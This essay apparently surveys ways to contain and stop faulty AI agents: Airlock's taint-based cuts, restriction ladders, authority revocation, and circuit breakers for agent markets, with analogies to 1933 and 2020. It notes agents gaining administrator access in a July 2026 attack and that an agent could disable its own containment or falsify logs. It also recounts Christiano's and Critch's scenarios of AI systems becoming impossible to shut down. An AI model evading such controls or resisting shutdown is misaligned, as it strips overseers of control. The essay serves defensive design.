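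This works only if everything the agent does passes through the wrapper. In July, agents had programs running on other companies' machines and administrator access to some of the systems that ran their own tests. Sha's condition that faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part therefore has to cover deliberate interference as well as accidents. The mechanism that stops the agents needs its own credentials and machines, which the agents must not be able to reach.

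## Airlock: stopping only the agents that a fault has reached

An operator that knows which agents a fault has reached can stop those agents and let the others keep working. Airlock, by Zhan and colleagues, is a detailed design for such graduated containment. It records what every agent reads, traces bad data forward from an alert, and blocks the actions that could result from that data. In the main tests, it let no bad action through after the alert and preserved most of the healthy work. But when the same software covered 63 agents, bad actions got through in 21 of 22 runs.

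### Permissions that can only shrink

Airlock runs on top of EdgeCitadel, software that starts agents and carries their messages. Each machine has a supervisor program called a site daemon. Agents have no device passwords and cannot contact one another directly. They send requests to the daemon, which checks their permissions, logs each request and passes it on.

When one agent gives a task to another, the second becomes its child in a delegation tree. The child's permissions follow one rule:

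Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child) ∩ Scope(parent).

The grant is what the administrator allows that agent to do in general. If a child's grant covers lamps and heaters, but its parent may control only lamps and door locks, the child may control at most the lamps. Each task can also have a time limit and a quota.

The tree stops agents from gaining permissions by delegating, but an agent acting on a wrong schedule can still do a lot of damage within the permissions it has. In that case, the daemon can pause a task, hold everything the task sends out, hold a single message or scheduled action, or permanently withdraw a permission.

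### Tracing what each agent read

Airlock combines the daemons' logs into a graph that only grows. Arrows connect each output to every task that read it, and connect successive conversation turns that share a memory. A piece of work is tainted if it is the source of the fault or if it used something that was already tainted.

Suppose one agent reads a calendar at 9:00, an error enters the calendar at 9:05, and a second agent reads it at 9:10. The error taints the second agent's work but not the first's. If the second agent then writes a note and a third agent reads it, the third agent's work is tainted too, even though that agent never opened the calendar.

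As a deliberate precaution, Airlock treats everything an agent received as used unless the agent declares which inputs it used. The graph tracks exposure to bad data, not its influence. In a trial with three coding assistants, Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on a shared board as tainted because of three pieces of text based on an outdated document.

Airlock's default response is full quarantine, which pauses all tainted work, blocks its outputs, and holds every tainted file and pending action. This requires no optimization, but it also stops the affected agents' harmless work.

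### A minimum cut worked by hand

The second response, the optimized cut, requires the operator to specify protected effects, which tainted work must never cause. Device commands and payments are natural choices. Airlock then draws a smaller graph of the work in progress, with arrows for what each agent could do next. Each switch removes some arrows and is given a weight, which is an estimate of the healthy work it would stop. Airlock looks for the set of switches with the lowest total weight that leaves no route from tainted work to a protected effect, known in mathematics as a minimum cut.

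In an invented example, an online shop has five agents. The forecaster has produced a wrong sales forecast, and the buyer, the pricer and the helpdesk agent have all read it. The payer gets invoices from the buyer and refunds from the pricer, but it has not received anything tainted yet. Bank payments and website prices are protected, but the helpdesk agent's answers to customers are not.

| Switch | Healthy jobs lost |
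|---|---|
| Pause the buyer | 6 |
| Block the buyer's messages to the payer | 3 |
| Pause the pricer | 5 |
| Block the pricer's messages to the payer | 2 |
| Withdraw the pricer's permission to change prices | 1 |
| Withdraw the payer's permission to make payments | 9 |
| Pause the helpdesk | 8 |

Bad data can cause harm by three routes: from the buyer through the payer to the bank, from the pricer through the payer to the bank, and from the pricer straight to the website. Blocking the buyer's and the pricer's messages to the payer and withdrawing the pricer's permission to change the website loses 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 jobs. Pausing the pricer entirely, while still blocking the buyer's messages, loses 3 + 5 = 8. Stopping all payments and price changes loses 9 + 1 = 10. The first option therefore loses the fewest jobs, whereas full quarantine would pause the buyer, the pricer and the helpdesk and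 lose 19. However, the first option leaves the helpdesk answering customers from a wrong forecast.

A switch is useful only if it takes effect before the action it is supposed to stop. Airlock counts it only if

now + planning allowance + control delay < earliest time of the action.

The default values are 50 milliseconds for the allowance and 400 for the delay. Suppose the buyer's next message will reach the payer in 300 milliseconds. Blocking the message or pausing the buyer could take 450 milliseconds, so both are ruled out. But the payer needs at least two seconds to make a payment, so there is still time to withdraw its permission. The minimum cut is now the one with a value of 10.

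This gives software agents something like a recoverable set. The shop is recoverable as long as some set of switches can block every route to a bad payment before the payment happens.

The definition is limited because Airlock's safety condition covers only actions that must not happen. Stopping a service that must keep running counts only as a cost, so Airlock would stop the payer even if it was about to pay the staff's wages. An operator can rule out a switch by giving it an infinite cost. But if the payer must keep paying and the buyer's message is already too close to block, no cut exists for even a faster solver to find, and the shop has no joint fallback.

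Finding the minimum cut is NP-hard if switches remove overlapping sets of arrows across many agents, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Airlock's switches are usually nested, though. Pausing the pricer, for example, does everything its two smaller switches do. Zhan and colleagues prove that when all the switches are nested, a single run of a standard maximum-flow algorithm finds the exact answer. In their tests that took about 0.03 milliseconds. A joint fallback needs this kind of structure to avoid searching through 2ⁿ combinations.

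### Fencing first and releasing later

Agents keep working while Airlock calculates, and logs from different machines arrive at different times. A cut that was correct when the calculation began may have a gap by the time the switches work. Airlock therefore starts by blocking more than it needs to:

1. **Fence.** Airlock applies the cut. It also labels all the work that tainted data could still reach, so that the daemons hold any new action this work starts. If time is short, it adds a broad hold on everything leaving tainted work.
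2. **Check.** Each daemon confirms its switches and reports its current place in the log. Airlock reads every log up to that place, works out again what is tainted, and checks that no route to a protected effect remains.
3. **Prune.** Airlock recalculates the cheapest cut and releases the holds that it no longer needs, but only if every route stays blocked.

Zhan and colleagues prove that once the check succeeds, tainted work cannot cause any protected effect, even while Airlock is releasing holds. They check each possible event in turn. A tainted agent's action can only reach work already behind the fence, a new action from labelled work starts on hold, and Airlock does not release a hold if doing so would open a route. The labels are essential, since 31 of 400 simulated runs leaked without them.

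The theorem does not cover the time between the alert and the successful check, which was typically 0.18 seconds in the main tests. It also does not guarantee that the check will ever succeed. If part of a log is missing, Airlock reports the result as indeterminate and keeps all its holds, much as a Simplex decision module leaves the fallback in control until it is safe to switch back.

### A bad schedule in a smart home

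Zhan and colleagues tested these responses on a smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplies a schedule once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule and then receives a user request every two seconds on average, and 30% of the requests involve switching a desk lamp. The assistant keeps its memory between requests. An automation agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule.

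The schedule contained an error. In the late-alert test, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, 15 of the 81 tasks were tainted and the lamp had received seven bad commands. Another 13 bad commands could still be prevented, the first of them due 7.6 seconds later. The table shows what happened after the alert, averaged over five runs.

| Response to the late alert | Bad lamp commands | Tainted answers | Correct answers | Healthy automation commands |
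|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Cut off the planner's future messages | 11 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Optimized cut | 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule at its source achieved nothing because the assistant had already read it. Blocking every device protected the lamp but also stopped the automation agent, which was unrelated to the fault. Full quarantine prevented all 13 bad commands and kept all 10 healthy ones.

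However, stopping the faulty agent's team did exactly as well as quarantine on all four measures, and it requires no record of who read what. The team happened to contain the assistant and not the automation agent, so a list of team members was enough to identify which agents to stop. Tracing is worth the extra record-keeping when bad data crosses from one team to another, which did not happen here.

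The optimized cut withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so the assistant kept giving answers based on the bad schedule. Zhan and colleagues had configured answers as unprotected, so the software worked as intended. Whether this is acceptable depends on what people use the answers for, since a wrong answer about when to take a medicine could do more harm than any lamp command.

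When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest response, rejecting the schedule, worked best. It succeeded in all five runs, and the assistant answered all 45 questions correctly. Each version of Airlock blocked the schedule in time in only one of five runs and averaged 9 correct answers. Rejecting a source is enough when the alert identifies it before any agent has read it, but an operator can't count on getting an alert that early.

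### Meeting rooms run by language models

A second test used language models and real lamps. A tree of agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, while an assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule. Zhan and colleagues ran the system 161 times, with five models and one mixture of models. They put one false booking into the calendar, except in some runs that had no fault.

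The models accepted the false booking whenever they read it. After the alerts, the agents issued 135 wrong lamp commands and room announcements without containment, and none with either version of Airlock. The lamps' records confirm this, since all 1,870 state changes matched a logged command and none of the 704 commands that Airlock held reached a lamp.

When the false booking entered at the top of the tree, quarantine silenced the assistant completely. The optimized cut let it continue, and it answered five of the six questions correctly, getting only the one about the affected room wrong. All six answers counted as tainted, so quarantine suppressed five correct answers to prevent one false one. In the smart home, none of the assistant's tainted answers counted as correct. The share of tainted work that is wrong therefore varies greatly between services, and an operator needs to know it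 before choosing between quarantine and the optimized cut.

### Larger workloads and rival controls

To compare the controls more broadly, Zhan and colleagues built seven workflows, each with seven agents on three sites and between 9 and 34 tasks. They replaced the language models with simple programs that followed fixed plans, so that every control was tested on the same fault. The comparison included the stop controls that come with A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, and with LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. A run counts as clean if no tainted protected effect occurred after the alert. In "rogue" runs, tainted agents also took undeclared actions and started new tasks.

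| Control | Clean runs, bad data | Clean runs, rogue agents | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 16% |
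| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The controls that ship with A2A and LangGraph either let faults through or discarded most of the healthy work. Returning to a checkpoint eventually completed the work, but required rerunning 111 tasks and repeating 25 actions in the outside world. Zhan and colleagues reviewed the documentation of seven common frameworks and protocols and found no control that identifies which agents have read a bad output.

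Airlock also did well against simpler rules on its own runtime. A rule that stopped every task downstream of the fault in the original plan was clean in all 54 runs but kept only 38% of the healthy work. A rule that blocked all protected effects was also clean in all 54 and kept 65%.

The case for the optimized cut over quarantine is weaker than it looks from the table. In 48 matched pairs of runs, the cut kept only 4.3 percentage points more work on average, a difference that could easily be chance. It also needed about twice as many control messages. Its large advantage came when tainted agents acted and started new tasks at every opportunity. Under those conditions, quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the cut kept all of it.

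Computing the minimum cut also made little difference to the results. A greedy version, which picks the best-value switch at each step, was just as clean and kept as much work. Ignoring deadlines caused a leak in only one of 12 runs, when the researchers had added a four-second delay to every control command. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which agents read the bad data and having switches small enough to target those agents. An operator could start with quarantine and add the cut later for services where pausing an agent is expensive.

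### What Airlock depends on

Zhan and colleagues assume that the faulty agents are not trying to evade Airlock. They cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a reason to build such a system, but the agents in that attack gained administrator access to OpenAI's own machines. An agent that gains the same access to a site daemon can switch off its own containment or falsify the log.

Airlock also needs an alert that identifies the right source. It can raise some alerts itself, and it caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or limits. A wrong entry in a schedule exceeds neither, so something else has to detect it. If the alert reports only a symptom, such as a wrong lamp command, Airlock works backward to a shortlist of possible causes. In 36 such tests, the symptom itself always came first on the list and the true source second. Starting from the symptom was enough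 in 27 runs but failed in all nine runs of a workflow where a bad plan had also fed other branches.

Every action must pass through a daemon. If an agent can send email through an account that Airlock does not control, the graph has no arrow for it and the theorem does not cover it.

Scale is the most immediate obstacle. In the 63-agent test, a single coordinator had to read every log, and entries typically arrived between 27 and 91 seconds late. Airlock still chose its switches within about half a second of most alerts, and the daemons applied them quickly. But it was using outdated information about what was tainted, and the check did not succeed in any of the 22 runs. Airlock correctly reported that it could not confirm containment, and it released no holds early. A monitor should fail this way, but the bad actions still happened. Zhan and colleagues suggest dividing the logs among several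 coordinators but have not yet tested this.

Airlock also does not fully handle restarting. It does not repair an agent's memory, so an assistant that has stored a bad schedule will still have it when somebody lifts the quarantine. An agent that opens a tainted file to correct it also becomes tainted. In the trial with coding assistants, this made Airlock recalculate 23 times during the repairs. Zhan and colleagues propose that a person explicitly approve repaired files, which seems sensible but would require staff to be available after every incident.

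### Ladders of restrictions

Airlock decides where to cut. Other designs concentrate on how severely to restrict an agent, usually with a ladder of levels. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose four:

1. The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and a person checks its high-risk decisions.
2. It may finish its current task but may not plan anything new until somebody has reviewed it.
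3. It loses certain tools or gets read-only versions of them.
4. It moves to an isolated environment, where its tools return realistic but fake responses.

They reserve termination for critical violations, because an abrupt shutdown may corrupt the agent's state or leave important tasks half done. Their example is a trading agent stopped mid-task, which leaves positions unhedged. A trading firm's kill switch has the same weakness. When a parent agent loses a tool, its subagents may have to lose it too, since otherwise the parent could delegate the forbidden task to them.

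The second level suits an agent that is halfway through a payment, provided the payment is correct. If the current task is faulty, the agent should not finish it. The fourth level is useful for studying an agent, but it doesn't help whoever depends on that agent. For example, an isolated agent that tries to pay a supplier gets a confirmation, but the supplier receives no money.

Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 scenarios written by a language model, with another instance of a language model as the judge. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 58% of attempts. They did not measure whether a system was safe after an agent moved to any of the four levels.

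*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) describes a similar series of escalating responses, which starts with slowing an agent's tool calls, then pauses and isolates the agent, and ends with an irreversible kill switch. It adds degraded modes, in which an agent keeps providing a limited service. For instance, a hospital agent that tries to open the wrong patient's records could still summarize the charts it is authorized to see but could not make new queries or change anything.

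*AGENTSAFE* also proposes that operators commit to a maximum time for stopping an agent, such as 200 milliseconds with 99.9% reliability. The idea is useful, but the figure looks ambitious. At the busiest site in Airlock's tests, the slowest 1% of control commands took about 2.3 seconds or longer. *AGENTSAFE* sets out a plan for testing all this but reports no results.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a ladder of restrictions in *SAFEHARNESS*, as part of a larger defence against attacks on agents. At level 0 an agent has all its tools. Level 1 removes destructive tools, level 2 also removes network access, level 3 also removes the ability to run code, and level 4 allows only reading. A confirmed attack moves the agent up one level and returns it to its last checkpoint. After a run of safe actions, for example five in a row, the agent moves back down one level.

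The whole defence cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 51% to 29% in a single agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 in its ordinary mode, and barely changed how many tasks the agent completed. When a second agent reviewed the first one's actions, unsafe behaviour fell from 45% to 26%, but task completion fell from 86.5% to 77.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute this drop to blocked unsafe actions. That is probably part of the explanation, since the share of attacked tasks that the agents completed safely rose from 48% to 59%. These results do not separate the ladder's contribution from that of the rest of the defence, and they come from one or two agents, far fewer than a population.

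The way agents regain permissions is questionable. An agent that can only read can easily take five safe actions in a row, so doing so is little evidence that the cause of the attack is gone.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Safe to Resume?* that rolling an agent back does not undo its effects outside the system. Tallam (2026) gives the example of an email, which cannot be unsent, in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. Tallam would therefore classify actions in advance by whether a later action can compensate for them, and require explicit permission for those that cannot be compensated for.

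Read-only modes work best for agents whose job is to inform people. An agent that orders a clinic's supplies does nothing useful in read-only mode, so although this mode looks like the mildest restriction, it affects the clinic as much as shutting the agent down.

### Agents that belong to many owners

Airlock's coordinator reads every machine's logs and can send orders to all of them, so in effect it needs a single operator. If the agents belonged to different companies, each company would have to let somebody else see what its agents read and decide when to stop them.

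The companies would also disagree about the losses. In the late version of the shop example, the cut with the smallest loss, nine jobs, withdraws the payer's permission. If the payer belongs to another firm, that firm bears nearly all the loss from a mistake by the shop's forecaster. It would have good reason to claim that its work was worth 50 jobs, or to refuse the order.

Even removing a permission gets complicated when owners share agents. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with two small graphs. In the first, agents A and B have each authorized C, and C has authorized D. If A withdraws its authorization, C and D should keep working because B's authorization is still valid, but a system that cancels everything below A's link would stop both. In the second, A has authorized C, and C has authorized D, which belongs to another company. If A's owner cancels everything in its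 own records, it stops C but not D.

Their rule is that an agent loses authority only if every chain of authorization leading to it used the withdrawn link. If reach(G) is the set of agents with at least one valid chain in graph G, the agents to stop after withdrawing link e are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

When there are several withdrawals, this calculation has to include them all at once. In the first graph, withdrawing either A's or B's link to C alone stops no agents, but withdrawing both links stops C and D. Software that handled the two requests separately and combined the results would stop neither agent.

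Shared agents were common when Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph. Thirteen had an agent with more than one source of authority, and eight shared an agent across owners. Their method identifies who should lose authority, but it does not deliver the message or handle an owner that signs false records. It also doesn't account for bad data. If C reads something false from A but still has a valid authorization from B, Liu and colleagues' rule would leave C running and Airlock would stop it, so a population with many owners needs both checks.

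It is also hard to tell whether a stop has worked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator that cancels a task, withdraws the agent's credential and sees its program exit. All three steps succeed, but the agent has already made a reservation with another provider and left a message in a queue, and a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a completed action. Checking each provider separately does not show that all work has stopped, because one provider may truthfully report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a message, while the recipient truthfully reports that nothing has arrived.

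Zhu and Wang therefore require each provider to refuse any new action under the old authority and to account for every message sent or received. Only a complete set of matching records proves that the authority has ended. In their small test suite, which involved no real providers, neither cancelling the task nor retiring the authority centrally stopped an action that was already scheduled. The action failed only when the provider's own system also refused it.

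If a provider cannot supply this evidence, the result is indeterminate, and waiting longer does not make it a success. Today's protocols do not oblige anyone to supply it. Under the widely used Model Context Protocol, the recipient of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work", according to documentation that Zhan and colleagues quote. Even willing providers would sometimes fail to supply the evidence. If a task has spread to ten providers and each independently supplies its evidence 95% of the time, the operator gets a complete set in only about 60% of cases.

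## Google DeepMind's proposal for tiered circuit breakers in an agent economy

Airlock needs one operator who can read every log. An agent economy, in which AI agents trade, contract and deliver services to one another and to people, has no such operator. To allow intervention when such an economy goes wrong, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest markets with automatic circuit breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). These begin by raising fees and can end by pausing all "non-essential" agent activity. The researchers don't define "non-essential", and the safety of the pause depends mostly on that definition.

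### Markets with gates

The idea builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same team. That paper uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade. The permeability of a sandbox economy is the extent to which events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa. If it is fully permeable, agents take part in the human economy, which is roughly the outcome the researchers expect by default. A completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses.

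An intermediate option is to give agents a separate currency. A crash in agent prices would not then directly empty anyone's bank account, and people could supervise the exchange of agent money for ordinary money.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a stronger separation of agent markets from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a network of specialised agents might become able to do anything that people routinely do, even if no single agent could, and that this might happen unnoticed. They call such a network "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, and a person would check outputs such as payments before they took effect.

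They also recognise a "leakage problem". An agent market is valuable only because it affects the real world, and every channel through which it does so can also let harm out. The human checks may fail too, once there are more outputs than people can read. They therefore propose a permeable market in which every channel is defined, monitored and gated.

### Triggers and tiers

The breakers would respond to measurements of the whole market. Suggested triggers include a jump in how often agents transact with each other, hoarding of resources by one group, and a surge in new tools created by agents. The mildest responses would raise transaction costs or limit requests for only certain fast-moving agents or parts of the market. The most severe is the system-wide pause. Every halt would trigger an analysis, and full operation would resume after somebody had classified the anomaly and, if necessary,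 contained it.

Tomašev and colleagues want thresholds that are hidden and changing, unlike the published ones on stock exchanges, because agents could learn to stay just below a published limit. Hiding the thresholds might also weaken the magnet effect, since traders can't rush to trade ahead of a threshold they can't see. However, owners would find it hard to prepare for a pause that might come at any time. A reasonable compromise would be to hide the thresholds but publish everything that happens once one is crossed, including who pauses, for how long and how trading restarts.

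The proposal contains no thresholds, durations or simulations, and it recommends first testing several market designs on narrow uses. So for now, the only way to judge the tiers is to work through an example.

### One cascade, tier by tier

Suppose 1,000 agents buy supplies for the shops, pharmacies and clinics of one region. Each places an order every ten minutes, for a total of 100 orders a minute. A faulty data feed then shows a large wholesaler's warehouse as empty. The other suppliers can fill 150 orders a minute, which is enough for all the agents.

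The 200 agents that normally buy from the wholesaler turn to those other suppliers. To be safe, each orders from three of them and plans to cancel two of the orders later, which raises the total to 140 orders a minute. Other agents notice that stocks are falling unusually fast, and some of them triple their orders too. Once 250 agents are doing this, orders reach 150 a minute and any further increase leads to refusals. The refusals alarm the remaining agents into tripling their orders, until all 1,000 agents together are placing 300 orders a minute when they need only 100, even though no agent has malfunctioned and no warehouse is empty.

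**Higher fees.** The first tier might start at 130 orders a minute and charge $3 for each order. At this point, a shop's agent might see a 5% chance that an order will fail, which would cost the shop $40 in sales. A second order reduces that expected loss by just under $2, so it isn't worth the fee. For a clinic that would lose $1,000, the second order is worth nearly $50, so its agent keeps the order. The fee therefore removes the duplicates that matter least. But it has to come early, because once the chance of failure reaches 50%, a second order is worth $10 to the shop and a third is worth $5, so a $3 fee deters neither.

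**Rate limits.** The second tier holds every agent to its usual one order every ten minutes. This brings the market back to 100 orders a minute whatever the agents believe. The limit relies on the proposal's separate measure tying each agent to a verified legal owner, because otherwise an owner could avoid it by starting two more agents. A clinic whose order fails has to wait ten minutes before trying again.

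Suppose the limits come too late. Haulage agents have tripled the price of a lorry in response to the flood of orders, and lending agents have cut the shops' credit because the shops' costs are rising. With three markets now affected, the breaker pauses all non-essential activity. Orders for a clinic's medicines presumably count as essential and continue, but it is less clear whether the lorries that carry them and the credit that pays for them also count.

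### The argument that there is no safe stop

Some people doubt that anyone could safely use the top tier in a mature agent economy. Their argument has three premises:

1. Essential services, such as food supply, medical care, electricity and payments, come to depend on AI agents.
2. Halting the agents then halts the services.
3. No substitute can take over in time.

If all three are true, a global halt does serious harm and cannot be a safe fallback.

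"In time" can be made more precise. For each essential service, let H be how long people can manage without it, S the time until a substitute with enough capacity is running, and R the time until the agents are working again. The halt is safe for that service if

min(S, R) ≤ H.

A town whose shops hold three days' food can get through a two-day pause in deliveries without a substitute. If agents control a hospital's drug pumps, H might be five minutes, so a substitute must already be on the ward.

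A single service that fails this test makes the halt unsafe, so an average across the economy is of little use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the same objection to measuring society's control over AI with one number, because improvements in some areas could hide poor protection in a critical one.

The argument rules out stopping every agent at once, but not a joint fallback in which some agents stop and others continue in a limited mode, so its conclusion is slightly too broad.

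### Christiano's automation failure and Critch's production web

Two earlier scenarios contain versions of this argument. In Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), some AI systems seek influence. While society is working normally, they gain it best by being useful, so people come to rely on them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures add to the shock and push other systems into conditions not covered in their training, so more of them fail. Christiano expects that society would eventually be unable to recover from such a "correlated automation failure", and that the influence-seeking systems would then have no more reason to cooperate.

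This is a breakdown, whereas people could plan a deliberate halt and carry it out in stages, but part of the reasoning applies to both. Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided people could cope without a large effort to reduce their dependence on fragile machines, and says this effort "might itself be very expensive". In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people would eventually be unable to take back the work they had delegated, both because they would have no other way to get it done and because the AI systems could stop them from trying.

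Christiano also warns that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. Well-designed lower tiers would have this effect. An agent market could need nothing stronger than fees and rate limits for years, and its first full pause would then also be the first test of whether people could tolerate one.

In Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies automate their management because their competitors do, and influence-seeking plays no part. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another. They form a "production web" that sells people plenty of cheap goods and that regulators can no longer follow. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, their facilities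 are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. In one version, people ask their governments for a shutdown, but it never happens because it would mean civil war against the companies and "the people depending on them to survive".

In that version, the obstacle is political, because too many people would fight a shutdown even if it were technically possible. Critch also doubts that stopping one company would help, because competitive pressure would lead others to take over its role.

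In the production web story, companies switch to purely digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits. This is awkward for DeepMind's proposal, because *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends separate agent currencies as a protection. The main difference is that Tomašev and colleagues also want a tamper-proof record of every agent's actions. Without that record, a separate currency could protect people's savings from the agent market but also keep regulators from seeing what happens in it.

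Both scenarios are plausible stories about dependence. Neither offers evidence of how quickly it will grow.

### Limiting dependence

The first premise describes something people can control. If every channel between an agent market and a hospital has a gate, someone can measure how much of the hospital's work passes through the gates and set a limit. This is the best argument for insulation, and it does not require a sealed market.

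Suppose a hospital pharmacy fills 1,000 prescriptions a day, 700 of which cannot wait. Agents normally fill s of the 1,000 and staff fill the rest. In an emergency, staff can fill 100 more than usual. If the agents are halted, staff can fill 1,000 − s + 100 prescriptions, which must be at least 700. The agents can therefore safely fill up to 400 a day.

If agents are cheaper or make fewer mistakes, the hospital gives up those benefits on 600 prescriptions a day to protect itself against something that may never happen. It also can't protect itself alone, because its wholesaler may depend on agents entirely. Tomašev and colleagues stress that permeability results from everyone's choices together, so no single participant can set it. In one of Critch's versions, countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind. Limits on dependence are therefore most realistic for services that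 already have a strong regulator, such as electricity and hospitals, and much less realistic for ordinary trade.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that few essential services depend on agents that heavily yet. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for over two weeks in June, and no hospital, bank or utility is publicly known to have failed as a result. Wuhan went four months without Apollo Go's robotaxis, but people could still take a bus or an ordinary taxi.

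These were easy tests, however. Fable 5 was three days old when Anthropic withdrew it, and users could switch to other models, whereas a pause of all agents would remove the substitutes too. Regulators need to know how much of each essential service would stop within an hour, or a day, if its agents stopped. No such figures seem to be public. A hospital or utility could get its own by switching its agents off for an afternoon while staff stood by. The pilot markets that *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends, such as one that manages a university campus's energy or a farming district's water, would also be good places to run this test.

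### The bank holiday of March 1933

The second reply is to accept the dependence but exempt critical work from the pause. The United States tried something like this in 1933, when it closed every bank in the country for a week.

The crisis grew out of a smaller halt on 14 February, when Michigan's governor closed the state's banks to save a large one in Detroit. Silber (2009) argues in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that the closure caused the panic it was supposed to prevent, because it confirmed people's fears that banks were unsafe. Between 8 February and 8 March, cash held by the public rose from $5.47 billion to $7.25 billion. By 4 March, every state had closed banks or restricted withdrawals.

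President Franklin Roosevelt then suspended all banking from 6 March. Silber describes this as the only complete stoppage of the country's payments system, and Federal Reserve History's *Bank Holiday of 1933* describes a week without any access to banking services. However, the proclamation, printed in the Statutes at Large (1933), let the Treasury Secretary permit exceptions. Regulation 10 of the U.S. Treasury (1933) allowed banks to do what was "absolutely necessary" to meet their communities' needs for food, medicine and other necessities, relieve distress, and pay usual wages.

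The banks reopened in steps. On Saturday 11 March, Roosevelt's *Statement by the President on Reopening Banks* (1933) announced that licensed banks in the 12 cities with a Federal Reserve Bank would open on Monday, and others on Tuesday and Wednesday. Dighe's *Saving Private Capitalism* reports that 70% of banks, with about 90% of deposits, were open by Thursday, but also cites an estimate that only 50% were. *Fighting "Fear Itself"* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2025) counts nearly 4,000 banks that never reopened or needed reorganisation.

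The restart went remarkably well. People queued to put money back, and by the end of the month they had returned two-thirds of the cash they had hoarded. Historians disagree about why. Dighe gives much of the credit to the government's review of the banks, even though officials improvised it in five days. Silber thinks only the naive could have believed that anyone had properly examined thousands of banks in a week. He thinks people trusted the reopened banks because the Federal Reserve had committed to supplying them with unlimited currency, which in effect insured every deposit.

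Overseers of an agent market would need to know which explanation is right. If the review made the difference, they have to convince owners that the restarted agents are sound. If the guarantee did, someone has to promise to cover the losses when the agents are not sound. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes insurance for agent markets, but to compensate for harm and encourage care, not to restart trading.

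People could manage for a week without banks partly because the hoarding that had brought down the banks had left them with more cash than usual. The $7.25 billion came to about $58 for each American, though some had far more than others. Shops also gave credit, and some towns and companies issued scrip, a substitute for money. There was still some disruption, and Time's *The Presidency* reported that food was expected to reach the market more slowly.

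In an agent economy, the equivalent of that cash is stock on shelves, fuel in tanks and money that people can spend without an agent's help. Good purchasing agents will tend to reduce these reserves, because idle stock is expensive. Each reduction shortens H, so a pause of the same length becomes more dangerous even if the agents work perfectly.

Michigan's experience also suggests a risk in the lower tiers. When one state closed its banks, depositors elsewhere had reason to fear that theirs might be next and to withdraw their money first. Roosevelt's closure prevented such runs because it covered every bank in the country. In the example of the 1,000 purchasing agents, a halt in one part of the market could similarly make agents elsewhere order everything they could before their own part closed. Fees and rate limits carry less of this risk, because an agent that can still buy later has less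 reason to rush.

Reopening in stages can also be unfair. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later. The stigma of reopening late lasted a decade, although it had no measurable effect on how fast local economies recovered. DeepMind's proposed market would keep permanent records of every agent's reputation. Those records should probably leave out an agent's place in the restart queue, which may have little to do with the agent itself.

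### The essential-worker lists of 2020

The pandemic caused a much longer pause that extended far beyond banking. On 19 March 2020, the American agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure published a list of essential workers. A longer version followed nine days later and added gun shop workers, among others. The list was only advisory and states made their own decisions, so a business could stay open in one state while its competitor across the border had to close.

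The lists worked in one respect. Food, electricity and payments remained available for months while much of the economy was closed, although shops sometimes ran short of particular goods. This is strong evidence that a modern economy can partly shut down without collapsing.

It was also expensive. American employers cut about 20 million jobs in April, output in the second quarter was 8% to 9% lower than in the first, and Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion. Closure orders did not cause all of this, since many customers would have stayed at home anyway. The pause could last so long mainly because governments replaced people's incomes. A long pause in an agent economy would need something similar for everyone whose income depended on the paused agents.

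The 2020 lists also exempted many people, by most estimates a third of American workers or more. The federal list included makers of food packaging and people who maintain farm equipment, because farms and food factories can't work for long without them.

### Which agents could keep working?

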